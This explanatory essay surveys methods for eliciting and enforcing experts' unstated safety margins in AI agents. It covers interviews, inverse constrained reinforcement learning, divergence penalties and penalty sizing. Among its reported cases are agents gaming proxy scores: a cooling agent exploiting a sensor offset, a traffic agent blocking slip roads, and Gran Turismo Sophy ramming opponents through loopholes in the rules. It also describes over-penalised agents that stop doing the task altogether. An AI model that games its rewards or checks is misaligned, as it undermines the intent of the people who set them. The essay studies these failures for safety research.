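For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons as each taught a junior doctor to perform a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards a researcher questioned each surgeon closely about the film, used the answers to list 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, and checked how many of these each surgeon had covered while teaching.

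| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One decision on the list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, which is a safety margin. Sullivan and colleagues don't report who mentioned this decision.

These figures may understate how much the surgeons omitted. The list came from interviews with them, so it leaves out anything that none of them could state even when questioned.

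*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar test with an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. While teaching it, three experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When they described the operation from memory in an interview, they covered 44% of the full list, which three more surgeons had helped compile. Detailed questions raised this to 66%, so even a careful interview with one expert missed about a third of what the group knew. Each study had only three teachers, so the exact percentages mean little, but every surgeon in the colonoscopy study left out more than half of the decisions.

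### Asking about an incident instead of a rule

Experts may have no rule in mind to report. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue that experienced fire commanders seldom compare options; they recognise a situation as typical, and the usual response comes to mind with it. Klein's research company therefore developed the critical decision method, an interview of about two hours about one real event. The method is now a standard tool in medicine. The review *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* covers 35 studies of how experts manage a particular clinical situation, and 23 of them used it.

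The interview has four main steps:

1. The expert chooses a hard incident, preferably a recent one in which somebody with less experience might have failed. Mistakes are especially useful.
2. She tells the whole story with few interruptions. The interviewer then goes back over it with her to build a timeline of what happened and what she knew at each point.
3. For each decision, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve, what else she could have done and where a novice would have gone wrong.
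4. The interviewer asks what would have happened if she had acted differently. Klein and MacGregor found this question particularly useful because it brought out the reasons for an action.

One fire commander described an overturned tanker of jet fuel burning on a motorway ramp. He kept his crew back until streams of water were in place to protect them, although the hydrant supply took about 15 minutes to arrive. The fire was burning straight up and seemed unlikely to spread much, so waiting would do little harm, but a remaining pocket of fuel could have exploded and killed the firefighters. If an agent's score counted only the time taken to put out the fire, the wait would look like a mistake.

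Because the method relies on memorable incidents, it can miss safety margins that work every day, which produce very few such incidents. An interviewer looking for margins should also ask about near misses and about times when a trainee did something that alarmed the expert.

### A worked example: gradual dosing

Suppose an intensive-care doctor describes a patient recovering from septic shock on a high dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient's pressure had risen well above the target, and a junior doctor suggested turning off the infusion pump. The intensive-care doctor instead lowered the dose slightly and waited. The answers below are invented, but they follow the medical facts given earlier.

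| Question | Answer | What it adds to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What did you notice? | The pressure was above target, but the drug might still have been holding it up. | When to start reducing the dose |
| Where would a novice go wrong? | He would take the good pressure as proof that the patient no longer needed the drug. | Why the mistake is tempting |
| What if you had turned off the pump? | The drug would have worn off within minutes and the pressure might have collapsed. | The harm that the margin prevents |
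| When would you reduce it faster? | If the pressure itself had become dangerously high. | An exception |

The interviewer can now write a rule: when the pressure is above target, lower the dose a little, wait for the pressure to settle and repeat, unless the pressure is dangerously high. If the interviewer had asked for general safety rules, the expert might have said only "monitor the patient carefully".

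An engineer still needs to know how much "a little" is, and the doctor may not be the right person to ask. At the hospital described in *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock*, nurses follow a written protocol. They usually lower the pump rate by 0.1 millilitres an hour when the mean pressure is above 70, which reduces the dose by 0.03 to 0.12 milligrams an hour. The limit that the sepsis researchers added to their agent was about 3 milligrams an hour for a 70-kilogram patient, or 26 times the largest of those steps. The comparison is inexact because the agent acted only once every four hours, but its limit was still far from normal practice.

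### Recording a habit as if it were a need

Experts can also keep a margin that protects nobody. Islam, Weir and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases for improving clinical decision support*, used the critical decision method with ten infectious-disease specialists. One complained of doctors who are anxious about stopping treatment and prolong it, but "never make clear in their own minds" why. An interviewer who recorded only what those doctors do would mistake a habit caused by anxiety for a safety rule.

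Asking experts what would have gone wrong without a margin helps identify needless margins, since a person acting only from habit may struggle to name a harm. But an intelligent expert can usually think of a plausible one, so proving that the margin is needed requires a test.

Part of the gradual-dosing rule has been tested in a randomized trial. Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, note that doctors usually decide from experience how fast to reduce the drug, with little published evidence to guide them. They randomly assigned 39 patients to ordinary care or to a computer that measured blood pressure every ten seconds and adjusted the pump every seven minutes. The computer could change the dose by up to 20% at each adjustment. At higher doses, a doctor had to approve any change of more than 40% over two adjustments.

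Patients in the computer group came off the drug in a median of 28.5 hours, compared with 57.5 hours for the others. Seven patients died in each group. These results suggest that the rule combined two habits, small steps and long waits, and that the long waits were unnecessary when a machine monitored patients closely. The trial was far too small to rule out a difference in deaths, and it did not test large steps.

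A developer who doubled every margin to be safe would harm some patients. *Echocardiographic measure of dynamic arterial elastance predict pressure response during norepinephrine weaning* notes that reducing norepinephrine too early can leave tissues with too little blood, while reducing it too slowly exposes the patient to needless side effects.

### Watching the agent and objecting

Experts can also watch what a trained agent does and object when something looks wrong, which might be easier than stating their margins in advance. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report that managers of large buildings could readily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but found it very difficult to list all the limits beforehand.

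Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, trained an agent to run the cooling plants of a university campus and a large commercial building, and rewarded it for using less energy. Before the trials, they and the sites' managers agreed on 59 limits on the agent's actions and 24 on the results, such as water temperatures. One limit stopped the chillers, which cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. The managers had never needed to state their limits so precisely. One temperature limit, for example, became a formula that depended on six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

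In three-month trials at two sites, the agent used about 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as evidence from two field experiments rather than from a lasting, widespread rollout.

Live operation exposed mistakes in the list, but most were limits that were too strict. Sometimes several limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. In other cases, the engineers found that the old controller was doing things the new limits forbade, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. Luo and colleagues don't describe the agent crossing a margin that everyone had forgotten to mention. So although the trials are good evidence that experts write imperfect limits, they only weakly support the idea that watching an agent reveals missing ones.

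The list may simply have been thorough. The agent was also designed to be cautious. It mostly considered settings close to the current ones and usually avoided actions whose results it couldn't predict well. The managers might have objected more often to a less cautious agent.

One episode shows why a stated limit has to be the real boundary. The cooling water was not allowed to exceed 45°F at the main sensor. The chillers' sensors read 2 degrees higher, so a chiller set to 45 produced water that measured 43 at the main sensor. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47, which brought the main reading to 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was right instead, the water was 2 degrees too warm. Operators who set the chiller to 45 would have been safe either way, perhaps without knowing they had a margin.

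Heron also reviewed the missions of its dogfighting agent, Falco, but Janes reports that the company was looking for "performance issues". Falco still flew its very close passes in the final, whether or not anybody had objected to them. Reviewers who are looking for ways to win have little reason to report a dangerous pass that wins, so a developer should ask them separately what they would never do themselves.

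Reviewers can object only to decisions they see, and spot checks, like short tests, miss rare events. If an agent crosses a margin no one has mentioned once in every 1,000 decisions, a manager who checks 100 decisions at random has only about a 10% chance of catching it. The cooling agent also retrained every day, so it could start crossing a margin after the managers had approved its behaviour.

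Interviews and reviews work well together. When an agent does something that makes an expert uneasy, the interviewer can use that incident to ask what she thinks would go wrong. Guide words, which the sepsis safety team used, can prompt her to consider failures that she has never seen and the agent hasn't yet produced.

### Criteria that doctors write for language models

OpenAI consulted professionals on a much larger scale for HealthBench, a test of language models it released in 2025. It worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The test has 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria written by physicians, or nearly ten per conversation. Writing criteria for a particular conversation is more like judging a case than listing general rules, so the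 doctors should find it easier to remember what matters.

A language model, GPT-4.1, does the marking. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model's marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This agreement is reassuring about the marking, but it doesn't show whether a second group of doctors would have written the same criteria. If every doctor forgot to mention a margin, comparing marks would not reveal the omission.

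OpenAI's best models at the time outscored answers written by doctors. The models may have given better advice, but the doctors may also have left out things that seemed too obvious to say, or taken care over something the criteria didn't cover. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and this matters more if developers use such criteria as a reward.

HealthBench also tests only what a model says, so it could check whether a model recommends reducing a drug gradually, but not whether an agent controlling the infusion pump would do so.

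### Disagreement and cost

Experts disagree even about how gradually to reduce a dose. In *Response to "Weaning order of vasoactive drugs"*, Jeon, Song and Suh (2019) answer two doctors who thought their trial had reduced norepinephrine too quickly. The trial tested whether to reduce norepinephrine or another drug, vasopressin, first. Low blood pressure appeared after a median of 2.0 hours in the norepinephrine-first group and 4.3 hours in the other, a difference the critics could cite in support. A developer who interviewed only the critics would have recorded a slower safe speed than one who interviewed only the researchers.

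One way is to interview experts separately and then combine their accounts. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six surgeons about the emergency airway operation. Each surgeon corrected their own account, and then all six reviewed a merged version. Trainees who learned from the merged version scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the operation on a model, compared with 15.14 for those who had the usual lesson. However, the marking checklist came from the same interviews, so the scores partly reflect how well trainees followed the list they had studied.

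*Using the Delphi Technique and Critical Decisions Method* (2026) combines interviews about recognising sepsis with a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The researchers used it to agree on how to train nursing students. Agreement is useful for a curriculum but can be risky for safety margins, because only one expert may have seen a particular accident. It would be safer to keep that expert's objection on record until somebody has investigated it. Klein and MacGregor also warn that experts may be unwilling to contradict each other for professional reasons, which is another reason to interview them separately first.

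Drawing out this knowledge takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise that a trained analyst captures. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months for one type of operation. At that rate, a team would need 25 to 50 years to cover 100 types of operation one after another.

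### Can a language model do the interviewing?

A language model could interview hundreds of experts at once and keep asking each of them follow-up questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) is one of a group of recent studies in which, according to Cho and colleagues, models question employees to gather information scattered around an organisation. That is easier in one respect than finding a habitual margin, because somebody in the organisation can usually state the missing fact. A model interviewing experts about their habits would have to identify what they had left out, and it might suggest an answer that they then accepted.

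Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of interviews to identify the steps experts follow. They gave it records of maths tutoring in which a novice and an expert had each responded to the same pupil's mistake, and it wrote down the steps that the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then gave different sets of guidance to people with no experience of tutoring maths and asked them to respond to new mistakes. After the usual exclusions, there were 456 participants in five groups.

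The model's guidance brought novices closer to the experts' scores than guidance earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. It also helped GPT-4o itself write better responses. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so it may have favoured its own guidance, although Cho and colleagues checked its marks against those of experienced tutors. The study did not involve safety margins. Responses earned points for being useful, caring and human-sounding, and the model's main contribution was to capture how experts phrase things.

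Comparing the records of experienced and inexperienced staff might still help find a margin that experts keep by habit. For example, a model might detect from dosing records that experienced nurses wait longer between dose changes than inexperienced ones. Somebody would then have to ask the experienced nurses what they are waiting for, and run a trial like Merouani's to find out whether patients need the wait.

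## Can margins be learned from what experts do and avoid?

An expert who can't state a safety margin may still reveal it by turning down an easy gain. If a courier in a hurry regularly drives past a short cut, something is probably wrong with the short cut. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to records of expert behaviour. A developer supplies a reward function and a set of demonstrations, and a program searches for constraints that would explain why the experts passed up reward.

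The method suits margins that are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a motorway, where the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Few drivers could write this as a formula, but a record of their driving shows the gaps they leave.

### Putting a number on a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea into a calculation. They assume that experts usually choose paths with high reward but sometimes choose worse ones. Suppose a candidate constraint C forbids certain situations or actions. The probability that an expert takes a particular path is then

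P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C)

if the path respects C, and zero if it doesn't. R(path) is the path's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that C allows. For several independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply.

The program looks for the C that makes the demonstrations most probable. C has to allow every path the experts took, but it should rule out as many other high-reward paths as possible, because removing each one makes Z smaller and the demonstrations more probable.

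In this example, three experts cross a grid of three rows and three columns, from the left end of the middle row to the right end. They move one square at a time and lose one point per move. They can make at most four moves and can't visit a square twice, which leaves seven possible paths. The direct path crosses the centre square in two moves. The other six take four moves, and only two of them avoid the centre, one along the top row and one along the bottom. All three experts take the top row.

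| Squares that C forbids | Chance that one expert takes the top row | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.04% |
| The centre | 50% | 12.5% |
| The centre and the square below it | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the centre makes the demonstrations 300 times as probable, which is good evidence that the experts were avoiding it. But also forbidding the square below it makes them another eight times as probable, even though three people could easily have gone the same way by chance. Accepting every constraint that raises the probability would mean forbidding everything the experts never did.

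Scobee and Sastry's program therefore adds one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. This helps, but with the stopping threshold from their own tests, the program would still add the lower square as a constraint in this example. It would not do so if even one expert had taken the bottom row.

Their main test used a larger simulated grid and 100 demonstrations. The program found most of the real constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move nobody had a reason to make because the goal was in the bottom-right corner. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. The program detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three squares outside it.

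### Learning the constraint in rounds

Nobody can list every path a car or a robot might take. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network that gives each combination of situation and action a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Their program then repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as forbidden.
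2. Record what the policy does and compare it with the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network, lowering its numbers for things the policy does and the experts don't, and raising them for things the experts do.

In the small grid, the first policy would go straight through the centre. The network would mark the centre as forbidden, and the next policy would go around it. The process ends when the policy behaves like the experts.

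Anwar and colleagues also push the network's numbers towards 1 so that it forbids as little as possible. This limits needless caution, but it treats an action as safe unless the demonstrations suggest otherwise, which is risky for a margin that the experts were rarely tempted to cross.

### Results from 2026

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested several methods, giving each 40 demonstrations per task in which people steered simulated robots from a keyboard. The table gives the average reward, followed by the average safety cost, which rises with each violation. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a constraint. SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros developed, discourages the agent from entering situations unlike those in the demonstrations, without inferring a specific constraint.

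| Task | People | Agent trained on reward alone | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4, cost 0 | 27.5, cost 49 | 21.9, cost 63 | 5.3, cost 34 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3, cost 0 | 58.8, cost 392 | 26.3, cost 5 | 27.1, cost 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1, cost 0 | 19.5, cost 299 | −14.1, cost 35 | −3.8, cost 70 |
| Push a box | 7.5, cost 0 | 1.5, cost 245 | −9.1, cost 56 | −0.6, cost 57 |

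Unlike the people, who never broke a constraint, every agent did. VICRL worked very well on the boundary task, which has the simplest constraint. It was no safer than ordinary training on the first task, and on the last two it was safer but failed to do the job. One of the two tested versions of Anwar and colleagues' method had a cost of 63 on the first task, about the same as its underlying training algorithm without any constraint.

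In the box-pushing task, people earned more reward than the agent trained on reward alone. They did not visibly give up any reward, so a method that looks for forgone reward had little to detect.

To learn what is forbidden, a program needs examples of forbidden behaviour, and collecting them can be dangerous. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this danger by generating the examples on a computer. Its program learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. It treats the variations that would have scored higher than the expert as violations. This assumes that the expert did as well as possible within the constraints, so anything that scores higher must break one.

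They compared this with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also needs data from possibly unsafe behaviour. The table shows the share of time a simulated vehicle spent in forbidden parts of four mazes.

| Maze | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues | Planner given the true map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

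Some of the remaining violations came from the steering, which cut corners even with the true map. In five robot tasks, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%, in the best case from 88 steps in every 1,000 to three.

This is progress, but even three steps in 1,000 would be far too many for an aircraft that must stay 500 feet from another. The conditions were also unusually favourable because the experts were computer programs pursuing a reward that the researchers knew exactly.

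### Danger, inability or lack of need

People avoid some actions for reasons unrelated to danger. Scobee and Sastry describe a simulated car that can reach 500 km/h and accelerate at 12 m/s². In the demonstrations, the real car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Both limits would show up as constraints. A developer who fitted a stronger engine would want to keep the speed limit and drop the acceleration limit, but nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes them.

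Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that the inferred constraint reflects the expert's limits even when the danger is real. A driver who never hits trees also never gets into a position from which hitting one is unavoidable. Because neither appears in her record, the program forbids both. The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers every situation from which that particular expert could not avoid the danger.

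Suppose a driver approaches a wall at 20 metres a second. If she takes a second to react and her brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², she needs 70 metres to stop. A machine that reacts in a tenth of a second, in a car with brakes twice as strong, needs 27 metres. A constraint learned perfectly from the driver would still keep the machine 70 metres away, and 43 of those metres would reflect her slower reactions and weaker brakes. When an engineer divides a margin into parts, she tries to separate this same mixture of need and human limits.

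Qadri and colleagues tested their theory with two simulated robots, one agile and one sluggish, steering around a round obstacle. They used about 200 demonstrations from each robot. The region inferred from the sluggish robot was clearly larger than the obstacle, while the region inferred from the agile robot nearly matched it. They point out that researchers usually test on agile systems, which hides this discrepancy. The use of agile systems may also explain why Anwar and colleagues could transfer learned constraints to agents with different bodies.

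One proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations from systems that move differently and treat as forbidden only what every inferred constraint forbids. This would remove the effect of weak brakes if some of the cars had strong ones, but not the effect of human reaction time if all the drivers were human.

When experts have no need for a move, the program can make two kinds of error. It may forbid the harmless lower square because nobody happened to use it, or miss a real ban, like the one on the diagonal move, because nobody wanted to break it. The missed ban is more dangerous if the agent later gets a new task in which the move would help.

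### Lapses, preferences and missing reasons

Scobee and Sastry's program can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If 99 experts go round the centre square and one cuts through it, the demonstrations have zero probability under a constraint against entering the square. Real experts seem to lapse much more often than that, judging by how often drivers followed too closely and doctors left low blood pressure untreated. Liu and colleagues describe a softer version, which only requires violations to stay below some average level. This version tolerates lapses in the data, but it also lets the agent commit them.

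The method also depends on knowing what the experts wanted. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same behaviour, so researchers usually assume they know the reward. If a program assumes that drivers only want to save time, it may wrongly infer a hazard on the short road when a driver takes the long way to enjoy the view. Such assumptions are especially doubtful for doctors, who weigh survival against comfort, side effects and the patient's wishes.

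*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) nevertheless applied the approach to records of sepsis treatment. Its program also uses each patient's earlier treatment, because doctors gave different doses to patients with the same current measurements. To get examples of violations, the program generated imaginary treatments with the target reward set very high.

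An agent trained without constraints would have changed the vasopressor dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 21% of its decisions, compared with 2.45% for doctors. An agent trained with the inferred constraint would never have done so. But its highest dose was only 0.11, while a typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2 and some patients received more than 0.75. Fang and colleagues criticise a hand-written penalty as too conservative because its agent gave no vasopressor, but their own agent gave very little more. A patient in severe shock could die without enough of the drug.

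They also report a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between the agent's doses and the doctors', against 0.32 for a policy of giving no drug. If the figures use the same units, an agent whose doses never exceed 0.11 can't differ that much from the doctors, so at least one of these results needs checking.

Fang and colleagues found that patients died more often when the inferred constraint penalised their treatment, and took this as a sign that the constraint detects bad decisions. But it may instead be detecting very sick patients, who die more often whatever their doctors do.

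Better algorithms can't recover information that the demonstrations lack, but other data sometimes can.

| Possible reason for avoiding an action | Data that would help to identify it |
|---|---|
| It is dangerous | Records of the same experts when the hazard is absent |
| The expert can't do it | Demonstrations by people with different skills and equipment |
| The task never called for it | Demonstrations of tasks in which it would pay |
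| The expert dislikes it | Demonstrations by many experts with different preferences |
| The reason is missing from the records | An interview about that decision |

Scobee and Sastry used the first of these remedies in their test with volunteers. They recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned a reward from those recordings before adding the obstacle. Pilots might be harder to study this way. Banger thought his training habits had stayed with him in a simulator where nobody could be hurt, so a record of him without the hazard might still contain the margin.

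*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) tries to separate shared constraints from personal taste by sorting demonstrations into groups with similar preferences and looking for constraints that all the groups respect. This would help with the driver who likes the view, as long as some of the other drivers don't share that preference.

Developers can also use an inferred constraint to question experts. For example, a developer can show an intensive-care doctor the doses that the program would forbid and ask what would go wrong with each. The doctor can then explain why experts gave something up in the places the program found.

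### Staying close without naming a constraint

A developer can skip the inference and just make it costly for the agent to behave differently from the experts. The agent then maximises

score − λ × divergence

where the divergence measures how far its behaviour is from theirs and λ sets how much that matters. Developers of chatbots already do something like this. When they train a language model on human ratings, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more often the agent does something than the original model would.

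Jessica Taylor proposed another method, quantilisation, in 2016. The agent considers the actions an expert might take, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the expert would choose it. If q is 10%, the agent can't take any action more than ten times as often as the expert would. If an expert makes a disastrous choice once in 10,000 fights, the agent makes it at most once in 1,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is, which makes quantilisation attractive for unstated margins.

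However, it weakens quickly when the agent makes many choices in a row. If the agent makes 20 choices, each from the better half of what an expert might do, some sequences can become about a million times as likely as they were for the expert.

### Where small differences lead

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example of the same difficulty from a simulator of diabetes treatment, where they scored an agent mainly on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual at each step looks almost normal one decision at a time, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. They therefore recommend penalising the agent for reaching unusual situations as well as for taking unusual actions.

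Their theory starts from a base policy, such as typical human behaviour. A score is a reasonable stand-in for what people want if the two are correlated in the situations that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when an agent trained on such a score does worse than the base policy, judged by what people want. This definition covers lost safety margins as well as cheating.

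They prove that

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the agent distributes its time from the base policy. If the agent does only half of what the base policy does, but twice as often, χ² is 1. If it does only a fifth, but five times as often, χ² is 4.

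Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent's score has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the true reward may have fallen. The formula also gives no guarantee if the agent does something the base policy never did.

χ² also punishes rare behaviour much more heavily than the usual KL penalty. Consider an agent that always takes an action which the expert takes once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence is 6.9, and the square root of χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues use as their penalty, is about 32. If the expert takes the action only once in a million times, the KL divergence merely doubles, while the other penalty rises to 1,000.

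The table shows the true reward in three of their simulators, where higher is better. Both penalties use χ², so the comparison isolates the effect of counting situations.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Score alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Score, with a penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
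| Score, with a penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulator, the score was average speed. The agent trained on the score alone made its cars block the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but left cars waiting indefinitely to join. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so a penalty for unusual behaviour prevented the blocking.

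The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot because its whole answer counts as a single action. The usual KL penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.81, and a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Training on the score alone reduced it to 9.16.

The results are strong evidence that staying close to a sensible base policy prevents the worst outcomes. They somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward to choose λ would have trained on it instead. But the results held over a fairly wide range of λ, so a reasonable guess might be good enough.

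### The agent keeps the experts' mistakes

In the pandemic simulator, an agent trained on the true reward did far better than the base policy, but even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap, because the good policies were too different from the base policy. A similar penalty might have kept AlphaGo from its early corner invasions, which professionals rarely played, because it would discourage unusual moves whether they were brilliant or reckless.

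A divergence penalty also treats experts' common mistakes as normal. An agent that stays close to doctors' records will leave low blood pressure untreated about as often as the doctors did, including when they should have treated it. An expert can at least inspect and correct an inferred constraint, whereas a divergence penalty doesn't list what it protects.

Quantilisation can make a mistake more common if the mistake improves the score. Suppose a developer scores car journeys on time and lets the agent choose from the fastest tenth of human trips. Drivers who leave short gaps arrive earlier, so tailgating will be more common in that tenth than in the full set of trips. If more than a tenth of all trips involve tailgating, the method allows the agent to tailgate on every trip. The developer could remove those trips from the demonstrations first, but only if somebody has told her that tailgating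 is a mistake.

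## How is a margin written into training, and what does it cost?

A developer who has learned of a margin still has to make the agent keep it. She can subtract points when the agent crosses it, limit how often the agent may cross it, or add a separate program that blocks the crossing.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a dogfighting agent gets one point for a win and loses one for a defeat. If it stays outside the 500-foot margin, it wins half its fights and averages zero. If it comes closer, it wins 90% and averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The agent therefore gains by crossing the margin whenever the penalty averages less than 0.8 points a fight.

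| Penalty | Average score from crossing, if every crossing is detected | If only half are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Staying out scores zero, so the agent crosses wherever the table shows a positive number. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed the gain from crossing divided by the chance of detection. That means a penalty above 0.8 if every crossing is detected, and above 1.6 if half are.

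The gain also varies from fight to fight. In a fight the agent is sure to lose, a close pass that makes it sure to win is worth two points, so a penalty of 1 would not prevent that pass. A developer who wants the margin kept in every fight has to base the penalty on the largest possible gain instead of the average. A flat penalty also gives the agent no further reason to stay outside 100 feet once it has come inside 500. A penalty that grows with each foot closer would give it a reason to keep its distance even then.

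*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) found that, for one method, a penalty factor that was too small might never bring violations under control, while all sufficiently large factors gave almost identical results. This makes sense because an agent that never violates the constraint incurs no penalty, however large the factor.

But this holds only if the agent can avoid crossing. Suppose a better agent wins 70% of its fights outside 500 feet, for an average of 0.4 points per fight, but ends up inside 500 feet in 5% of them because the other pilot turns towards it. With a penalty above 8, the agent loses more points from those accidents than it earns from the fights, so it does best by turning away from every fight. With a penalty below about 0.4, it crosses on purpose. The developer has to choose a penalty between these two values, usually without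 knowing any of these numbers.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, erred in both directions. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe training it to race people in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. A little accidental contact between cars is acceptable in racing, but causing a crash is not. The rules are ambiguous, so human judges called stewards decide each case, partly by what the contact did to the cars involved. A penalised driver must slow to 100 km/h in marked parts of the track. The agent received a signal from the game when two cars had touched, but no signal showing whether anybody deserved a penalty.

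The racing agent earned reward for progress along the track and for gaining on nearby cars. In its first tests against skilled players at the game's developer, it also lost reward for every collision, whoever caused it. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars or giving way to them. To see the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled off to the side of the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone.

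The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Every version had loopholes, and the agent learned to hit other cars in ways the rules did not penalise. Just over a week before its first public race, it was pushing opponents out of the way and blocking them so aggressively that testers expected the stewards to disqualify it.

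In that last week the team settled on a combination:

- a small fixed penalty for any contact, regardless of fault;
- a penalty for running into the car ahead, proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so that a 20 km/h bump costs four times as much as a 10 km/h one;
- on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, an extra penalty for collisions that the agent had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

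The fixed penalty closed the loopholes because it applied to every contact, and it was small enough not to deter the agent from driving. The other two penalties could then punish clear misconduct heavily.

Four copies of the agent raced four of the world's best players, first in July 2021 and again in October.

| | 2 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Points, agent's team | 70 | 104 |
| Points, human team | 86 | 52 |
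| Agent's collision penalties | 2, and a warning | 2 at Sarthe |
| Humans' collision penalties | 1 | 1 at Sarthe, and 2 warnings |

In July, the agent was already faster than the best humans over a single lap. Before October, the team enlarged its neural network, adjusted the rewards and improved the opponents it trained against. The stewards still penalised it at least twice in October, so a drop in penalties can't explain why it did better, though with so few penalties a real improvement in its racing etiquette might not show.

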